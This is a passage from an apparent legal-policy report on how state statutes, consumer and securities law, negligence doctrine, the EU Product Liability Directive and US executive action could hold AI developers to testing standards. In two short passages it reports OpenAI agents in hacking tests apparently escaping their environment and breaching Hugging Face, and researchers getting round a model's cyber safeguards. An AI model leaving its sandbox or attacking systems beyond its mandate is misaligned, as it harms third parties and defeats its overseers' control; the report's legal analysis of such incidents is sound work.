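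The older law has practical advantages for him. It covers misleading statements to the public wherever a company makes them, so he doesn't have to find the broken promise in a published framework. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but judges can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties, calculated this way, against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of surgical mesh. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

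Newsom's administration wants to go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. If the Legislature adopted these proposals, a developer could no longer avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework, and NIST's guides would be an obvious source for the standards. Newsom has signed two related bills, SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

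### New York, Texas and Colorado

The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, so a NIST guide can become enforceable in the same way as under SB 53.

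The amended act differs in a few respects. Developers get 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and it appears to have some power to make rules. If so, New York could require more detail than developers volunteer. Illinois has also passed a law on frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that considers mandatory transparency the right place to start.

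Texas law protects some companies that follow NIST's guidance. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 forbids developing or deploying AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as inciting suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A defendant can escape liability if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile on generative AI, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. Compliance alone is not a defence, because the company must have found the violation itself. A company that discovers a violation through red teaming or other testing has the same defence even if it doesn't follow the profile.

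The Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so the defence changes whenever NIST revises it. But the defence probably matters little to frontier developers, because they are unlikely to build a model with the intent needed to violate the act, and the act doesn't require them to test for dangerous capabilities.

Colorado offered a similar defence in its AI Act of 2024, which covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. The state postponed the act to June 2026, and xAI sued to block it on 9 April, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*. The US Justice Department joined the challenge. Colorado appears to have replaced the act in May with a narrower law on automated decisions, which is due to start in January 2027 and seems to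 contain no such defence.

| Law | Role of NIST's guidance | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding if the developer writes it into its framework | $1 million per violation | In force, no known penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to start in January 2027 |
| Texas, 2025 act | Supports a defence | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | In force, no known use of the defence |
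| Colorado, 2024 act | Would have supported a defence | $20,000 per violation | Apparently replaced before it took effect |

In all four states, the acts let only the Attorney General seek these penalties.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override state laws on AI, and it has considered doing so several times. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without the provision. Later draft bills, including the Great American AI Act, have not become law.

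President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to look at withholding some broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. No federal statute yet governs how developers test frontier models. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets, but the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

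If it did sue, the duty to publish might be easier to attack than the duty to comply. Companies can argue that a law forcing them to describe their views on risk violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. xAI has sued over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, so judges may consider a related argument before anyone challenges SB 53 on those grounds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of consensus on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition, and points to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

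SB 53 does not apply where a federal statute overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If one of CAISI's access agreements is a contract and forbids the developer from revealing a classified test result, the developer could leave that result out of its California report.

### False statements about testing

A developer can also be penalized for what it says about its tests. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Two older federal laws cover statements of any kind.

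Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company made a claim or left something out in a way that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Consumers cannot sue under section 5, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It can order the company to stop, and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

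The FTC has already used government test results in such a case. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision had no good evidence for advertising its facial recognition software as among the most accurate on the market. NIST had tested the company's algorithms, and none ranked in its top 100. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable testing. CAISI's results could serve the same purpose if a developer made claims about a model's safety that CAISI's published findings contradicted. However, the FTC has become less eager to pursue AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the president's AI Action Plan.

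States have similar consumer laws and are using them more readily. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*. According to PPC Land, the complaint contrasts the company's public statements about safety with what the state says happened. Like Bonta's case, this one depends on what OpenAI told the public, and Florida does not need an AI-specific statute to bring it.

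Investors have a harder task. To win damages under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, they must prove all of the following:

- The company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact.
- It knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.
- They relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares.
- They lost money because of the falsehood.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the same law, does not have to prove reliance or loss. If the false statement is in the document a company files to sell shares to the public, investors can sue the company under a different statute without proving intent.

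Investors have particular difficulty suing under these laws over a pledge about future testing. If a company says "We will test every model for biological risk before release" and breaks that promise a year later, the breach does not show that the promise was false when made. Investors would need evidence that the company never meant to keep it, or that it was already skipping the tests. A plaintiff can more easily challenge a statement about past testing, such as "We tested this model for biological risk", by checking it against the company's records. SB 53 avoids the problem with pledges by penalising the broken promise itself.

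Vague commitments are hard to enforce under all these laws. Judges call claims such as "safety is our highest priority" puffery, meaning statements too general for a reasonable person to rely on. In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers breached in 2020, a federal judge treated specific and general claims differently. In July 2024 he allowed the SEC to pursue fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website, which made specific assertions about passwords and access controls. He dismissed the claims about blog posts and press releases that praised the company's commitment to security, ruling that they were puffery. The website statement also said that the company followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but the judge did not need to decide whether that was false, and the SEC dropped the case in November 2025 before trial.

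## Guidance as evidence in negligence cases

A developer that says little about its testing can avoid most claims for false statements, but it can still be sued for negligence if it tests carelessly and someone gets hurt. Anyone who has suffered a kind of harm that negligence law covers can sue without relying on an AI statute, and the usual remedy is damages. A judge or jury may treat an institute's testing guide as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, although the guide isn't conclusive. Several pending suits accuse AI companies of inadequate testing, but none appears to rely on a guide from CAISI, UK AISI or J-AISI.

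### Where a guide enters the claim

An American plaintiff normally has to prove four elements:

1. **Duty:** the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
2. **Breach:** it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in the circumstances.
3. **Causation:** the breach led to the harm by a reasonably foreseeable route.
4. **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered a loss that negligence law compensates.

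Lawyers call the level of care in the second element the standard of care, and guidance matters most here. Suppose a developer releases a model without red teaming its safeguards, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. An injured patient could point out that draft AI 800-1 recommends red teaming against this kind of misuse. The developer could reply that AI 800-1 allows other methods and that the developer's methods were just as good. The jury would decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

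Ignoring a voluntary guide is not negligence in itself. Under a rule called negligence per se, American courts treat breaking a statute or regulation as negligence if the law was designed to prevent the kind of accident that followed and the violator has no good excuse. NIST's guides are neither statutes nor regulations, so the rule does not cover them.

A plaintiff in California might use SB 53 to get around this. Under the state's Evidence Code, courts presume a lack of care when a person violates a statute and causes the type of injury it was meant to prevent. If a developer promised in its safety framework to follow a NIST guide and then didn't, a plaintiff could argue that the presumption applies. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

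A developer can also take on a legal duty by volunteering to protect others. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which covers people who take on such a task and then do it badly. The plaintiff usually has to show that the poor work increased the danger or that somebody relied on the undertaking. A developer that publicly adopted AI 800-1 and applied it carelessly might face such a claim.

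### Custom

The leading American case on industry practice concerns two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The tugs' owner argued that most companies did not supply radios, and indeed only one line did.

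Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and they gave the barges great protection. The lack of a legal requirement did not excuse the tug owner either. The only radio statute in the case required transmitters for calling for help, so Hand found it irrelevant.

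A court had already applied this principle in 1880. In *Mason v. The Steam-Tug William Murtaugh*, the Southern District of New York refused to excuse a tug for towing a coal boat with open hatches in a strong wind, even though this was customary and saved money. Some later judges have given custom more weight. In *SEC v. Crofters*, a 1972 securities case quoted by the legal database vLex, a federal court in Ohio said that judges override custom only when later technology has made it negligent.

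Under Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, following custom is evidence of care but does not rule out negligence. If someone departs from custom in a way that increases risk, that is evidence of negligence, but a jury does not have to find negligence.

A testing guide becomes a custom only when companies follow it. If every large developer ran the repeated tests that the Princeton researchers want in AI 800-2, a developer that ran each test once would have to explain why. If few did, a plaintiff could still use the guide to show that the precaution was known and available, as the radios were in 1928. The comparison is imperfect because Hand could say that a radio worked, whereas NIST's authors called their approaches to misuse testing "nascent".

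Compliance works the same way. A developer that followed every recommendation in AI 800-1 would have good evidence of care, but it could still lose if it knew about a danger the guide did not cover, or if its own staff had warned that the recommended tests would miss something. A few statutory safe harbours, such as the one in Texas, change this for particular claims.

### Putting a price on a missed test

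Hand later expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

When a precaution lowers the probability of a loss without eliminating it, B has to be compared with the average loss the precaution prevents. Suppose a recommended test costs $200,000 and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 million loss. The average loss is $500,000, so the test breaks even if it cuts the chance by 40%. If it halves the chance, it saves $250,000 on average, and leaving it out looks negligent. If it cuts the chance by only a fifth, it saves $100,000 on average, and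 leaving it out looks reasonable.

A test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result. If this test would detect a dangerous flaw 80% of the time, and the developer could fix half of the flaws it detected, the chance of the loss would fall by 40%, and the test would only just pay for itself.

The answer also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well:

| Chance of a $500 million loss | Average loss | Cut in risk needed to justify a $200,000 test |
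|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 million | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | Even removing the risk would not be enough |

Each side's expert could defend a different row. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but lawyers argue about the same quantities, including delay, which adds to the burden. If testing postponed a launch and cost the developer another $1 million in profit, the total burden would be more than twice the average loss in the middle row.

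Plaintiffs may find the size of the loss easier to establish than its probability, since developers have described it themselves. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for Public Citizen and three other groups, cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint also quotes the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. That estimate makes catastrophe sound foreseeable, but it can't be used to calculate how much a particular test of a particular model would have reduced the risk.

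### How courts have treated voluntary guidance

Courts often admit voluntary safety guidance as evidence. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), a construction accident case, New Jersey's highest court let the jury see safety codes that lacked the force of law. Jurors could use them to judge whether the contractor's methods were sound, but did not have to treat them as rules.

In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, a New York tenant sued his landlord after the glass door of his bathtub shattered and injured him. The jury awarded $240,000 after hearing that shatterproof glass was becoming standard in bathrooms and that federal publications had warned about ordinary glass. The state's highest court approved of this evidence, even though neither the practice nor the publications were binding. It still ordered a new trial because the judge had also admitted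 a glass safety statute that did not apply to old doors.

The same court was less receptive in *Diaz v. New York Downtown Hospital* (2002), in which a patient alleged that a technician had assaulted her during an ultrasound. Her expert relied on American College of Radiology guidelines that recommended having a woman present. The court rejected the claim against the hospital because the expert had not shown that hospitals generally accepted the recommendation. Judges give professional custom unusual weight in medical cases, so a plaintiff suing an AI developer might not need to prove as much. But a plaintiff whose expert relied on AI 800-2 alone would run a similar risk of having the claim rejected.

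Two federal cases on computer security are closer to AI. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a company's stolen passwords to take more than $500,000 from its account. A statute on bank transfers required "commercially reasonable" security, and the appeals court relied partly on guidance from a council of federal banking regulators in deciding that the bank's security did not meet that standard. Regulators inspect banks against that guidance, however, while developers face no such inspections under NIST's AI guides.

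In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. The appeals court replied that an FTC guidebook, though not binding, had advised against many of the practices in the case and could have helped the company see that its security might fail a cost-benefit analysis. Both courts used voluntary guidance to judge whether a company had acted reasonably, though neither case was a negligence suit.

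NIST's own documents appear mostly in data-breach litigation, where plaintiffs routinely list parts of its Cybersecurity Framework that the defendant allegedly failed to implement. Judges often let the negligence claims continue at the first stage, when they assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Most surviving cases then settle, so courts have rarely had to decide how much weight a NIST document deserves. National Law Review's *NIST Releases Risk ‘Profile’ for Generative AI* (2024) notes that NIST's frameworks have influenced industry standards, although it calls the AI framework abstract.

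A lawyer also has to get the guide into evidence. Statements made outside court are normally hearsay if a party uses them to prove that their contents are true, and hearsay is normally inadmissible. Under the federal rules, an expert who regards a publication as reliable can read passages to the jury but usually cannot give the jury the document. Congress has barred any use of NIST's reports on building collapses in damages suits, but no similar ban covers its AI guides.

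English judges, who decide most negligence cases without a jury, also treat guidance as evidence. Parliament has written this approach into law for the Highway Code, the official guide for road users. Either side in a lawsuit can rely on a breach of one of its rules, though the breach is not an offence in itself. Parliament could give UK AISI's guidance the same status without making it compulsory.

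Japan's Supreme Court has given some private guidance more force than this. In a 1996 case, a doctor had checked a patient's blood pressure every five minutes after an anaesthetic, as was customary, although the drug's package insert specified every two. The court held that a doctor who departs from an insert without a good reason is presumed negligent, and that following custom does not excuse the departure. A plaintiff might compare J-AISI's guides with such inserts, but a manufacturer writes an insert about its own drug, whereas J-AISI offers general advice about other companies' models.

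### Obstacles in AI cases

Few courts have decided whether AI developers owe a duty to the people their products harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the suit to continue, reasoning that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

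A duty of care is harder to show when a user hurts a stranger, because companies generally have no duty to protect people from third parties. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A guide to testing models would not help much in that case, because the claim concerns what OpenAI should have done about one user.

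Plaintiffs must also prove that the missing test would have made a difference. A developer could argue that the test would have found nothing, or that the attacker could have used another model or a search engine. CAISI's planned guide on uplift studies deals with the second argument. If 12 of 40 novices completed a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help and 11 of 40 completed it without the model, the developer would cite that result to show that its model probably didn't cause the attack. If 30 of 40 had completed it with the model's help, the plaintiff would cite the result instead.

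A criminal's deliberate act can break the chain of causation, but it usually doesn't if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent, as when a caretaker leaves a building unlocked and a thief walks in. Guidance may help plaintiffs more on this question than on the standard of care. A developer can hardly call a cyberattack unforeseeable if, before the model's release, NIST had published a document on preventing that kind of misuse.

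Many victims of an AI incident would lose only money. Negligence law usually compensates financial losses that follow from an injury or damaged property, but not financial losses on their own. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income. Shops that closed because an AI agent had disabled a payment network might also be unable to recover theirs. There are exceptions, especially for personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue over financial losses after hackers stole their records from their employer.

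A plaintiff will struggle to show that a developer departed from the guides where they advise it to "consider" a practice. A jury must also judge a developer by what it could have known when it acted. Both AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 still appear to be drafts, and a defendant would argue that a careful company may wait for the final text.

### Whether guidance will shape the standard

Some lawyers expect voluntary guidance to influence courts anyway. Shackelford and colleagues (2015) argued soon after the release of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework that it could help define reasonable care in computer security. The law firm Ropes & Gray, discussing the voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409, observes that such schemes tend to become standards of care in practice once most of an industry takes part. In a 2024 RAND report, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded that developers could reduce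 their exposure to tort claims by adopting the industry's leading safety practices.

Choi (2024), a law professor, argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that NIST's software frameworks leave too much to companies' discretion to work as real standards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) doubts that negligence law is adequate, because plaintiffs will often be unable to identify a specific precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the harm. He proposes making developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful, and allowing punitive damages for near misses that could have become catastrophes.

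The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different kinds of guidance in mind. As Choi argues, a broad framework gives a jury little to compare with a company's conduct. A recommendation to repeat each test, or to give red teams the information an attacker would have, is specific enough for that comparison, and would be much stronger evidence if the large developers followed it. Weil's objection is harder to answer, because guidance can't recommend precautions that haven't been invented.

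### The pending suits

Most current cases concern conversations with ChatGPT. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* counted roughly a dozen suits alleging harms such as delusions and suicide. Most of them accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o in May 2024 before a rival Google product. In the best-known case, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, his parents' *First Amended Complaint* contains two negligence claims, one about the product's design and one about a failure to warn.

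Plaintiffs have preferred to compare OpenAI's conduct with its own documents. A complaint over a fatal overdose alleges that ChatGPT's advice on drugs "ran contrary to OpenAI’s own safety metrics", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The *Complaint* (2026) in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a San Francisco case, refers to the company's risk-management framework and its Model Specifications, which set out how its models should behave.

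A company's internal rules are persuasive evidence because the company can hardly call them impractical, but they don't set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped in a shop relied on the retailer's safety manual. Indiana's highest court ruled that a company may set itself rules stricter than ordinary care, and that breaking such a rule isn't necessarily negligent. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise be discouraged from writing such rules.

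Florida's June 2026 suit includes counts of negligence and gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT's safety adequately and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed out GPT-4o without enough review. These counts do not name an outside standard for adequate testing, and at trial the state would need one or an expert who could supply it.

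It isn't surprising that these complaints don't cite institute guidance. GPT-4o came out before NIST published its first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and before J-AISI published either of its guides. In addition, much of the institutes' work deals with weapons and cyberattacks rather than with a chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager to kill himself. J-AISI's guide to evaluation perspectives covers harmful output more generally, so it might be relevant in a case about a later model.

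California's suit over the Hugging Face attack raises the testing issue more directly, because the harm came from OpenAI's own tests, with no criminal user involved. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

However, California Attorney General Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares), not negligence. His arguments still resemble those in a negligence case. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. He does not appear to cite any of the institutes' guidance.

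OpenAI's public response resembles the tug owner's defence. According to The Straits Times, a spokesman said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If that is true, it is some evidence the problem is difficult. After *The T.J. Hooper*, it would not be a complete answer in a negligence case, because all the labs might have been testing with too little protection.

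The suit by Public Citizen and the other groups is also based on unfair competition and contains no negligence claim. It asks the court for an order against the developers rather than damages, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove what a particular missing test would have prevented.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will let injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, if they prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

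The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses the property only for professional purposes. Loss or corruption of data is covered only if the victim does not use the data for any professional purpose. The directive does not cap compensation. A business that loses income in an AI-assisted cyberattack cannot claim under the directive and would have to rely on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

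Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements and reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse. A testing guide could help show which kinds of misuse a developer should have foreseen. The presumption of defectiveness applies when a product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, so breaking a voluntary guide does not trigger it. A plaintiff might argue that the AI Act's testing duties for the most capable models are mandatory requirements of this kind, but courts have not yet decided the question.

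Developers may also have to reveal their test results. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

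The institutes' guides could matter most when a developer defends itself. In most member states, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter what the company's engineers knew. If CAISI or J-AISI had already published a method that would have revealed the flaw, the developer would find this defence very hard to prove. The relevant period can continue after release while the developer controls the model, for example through updates, so a guide published after launch might also defeat the defence.

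## Executive pressure behind voluntary testing

The US government can put pressure on a developer within a day, while a negligence suit can take years. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for testing AI models with strong cyber capabilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both worldwide. The department did not rely on the testing scheme or on any NIST guide, but the episode gave other developers a reason to hesitate before refusing a government request.

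### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump's order was milder than a draft scrapped in May, which had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Section 3 of the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals with testing and has three parts.

Section 3(a) directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting other officials. It is slightly unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also applies it to each model, but presumably the director does both. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers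 "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) of the order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as news reports often say. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

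Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. An agency cannot cite section 3 as authority to require a licence, but it can still use any power Congress has given it, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also says the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue the government for ignoring section 3(c).

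The order sets no penalty for staying out of the framework. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short.

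NIST has only a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The order does not mention AI 800-1 or AI 800-2, so a developer could follow both guides and still not know how its model would score on the NSA's benchmark. The order may also explain why CAISI stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

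### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished by its deadline. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which observers had expected to see. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

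Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports. Companies that were not invited had to rely on leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contents:

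- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models.
- During the review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed access logs.
- Several officials take part in the review instead of one office or agency.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more realistic but leaves little time for fixes.

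On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argue that the framework "must be public". CBS News reported that it was still unpublished the next day, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

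This makes compliance difficult even for a willing developer. Suppose a start-up has trained a closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It couldn't run the classified benchmark during training, so it can't tell whether to leave a month for government review. It can ask, but it doesn't know how long an answer will take or how the government will protect its trade secrets. If officials say the model is covered, the start-up can't check the scoring. AI 800-2 advises evaluators to state how uncertain a score is, but nobody outside the process can see whether the NSA does. Constantin (2026) similarly objects in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that companies cannot evaluate or challenge a classified threshold.

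Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them and foreign spies could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers important. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as whom to contact and who will see the model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

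American law protects companies from secret rules mainly when the government enforces them. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice of its policy. The Freedom of Information Act also stops an agency from using a general rule against someone if the agency should have published the rule and didn't, unless that person actually knew its terms. The companies at the August meeting might therefore have less protection than those that weren't invited. Neither protection helps much while the framework is voluntary, because a company that ignores it has no penalty to challenge.

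### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were versions of the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down,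 citing a national security threat without giving details.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick partly relented on 26 June and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next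 day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests.

The two sides disagree about what led to the directive. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials called the controls a last resort. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee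 that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

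The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the finding was. The company later reported that several older and less capable models could reproduce the results. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report and is the source for CAISI's opinion. The government does not appear to have published its own evaluation, so outsiders can't properly compare the two sides' cases.

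### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler testified that such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A company that wilfully breaks export law can face criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. Anthropic therefore risked much more by ignoring the letter than it would by ignoring AI 800-2.

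The letter's legal basis is doubtful. It cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on exports to foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several difficulties:

- The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.
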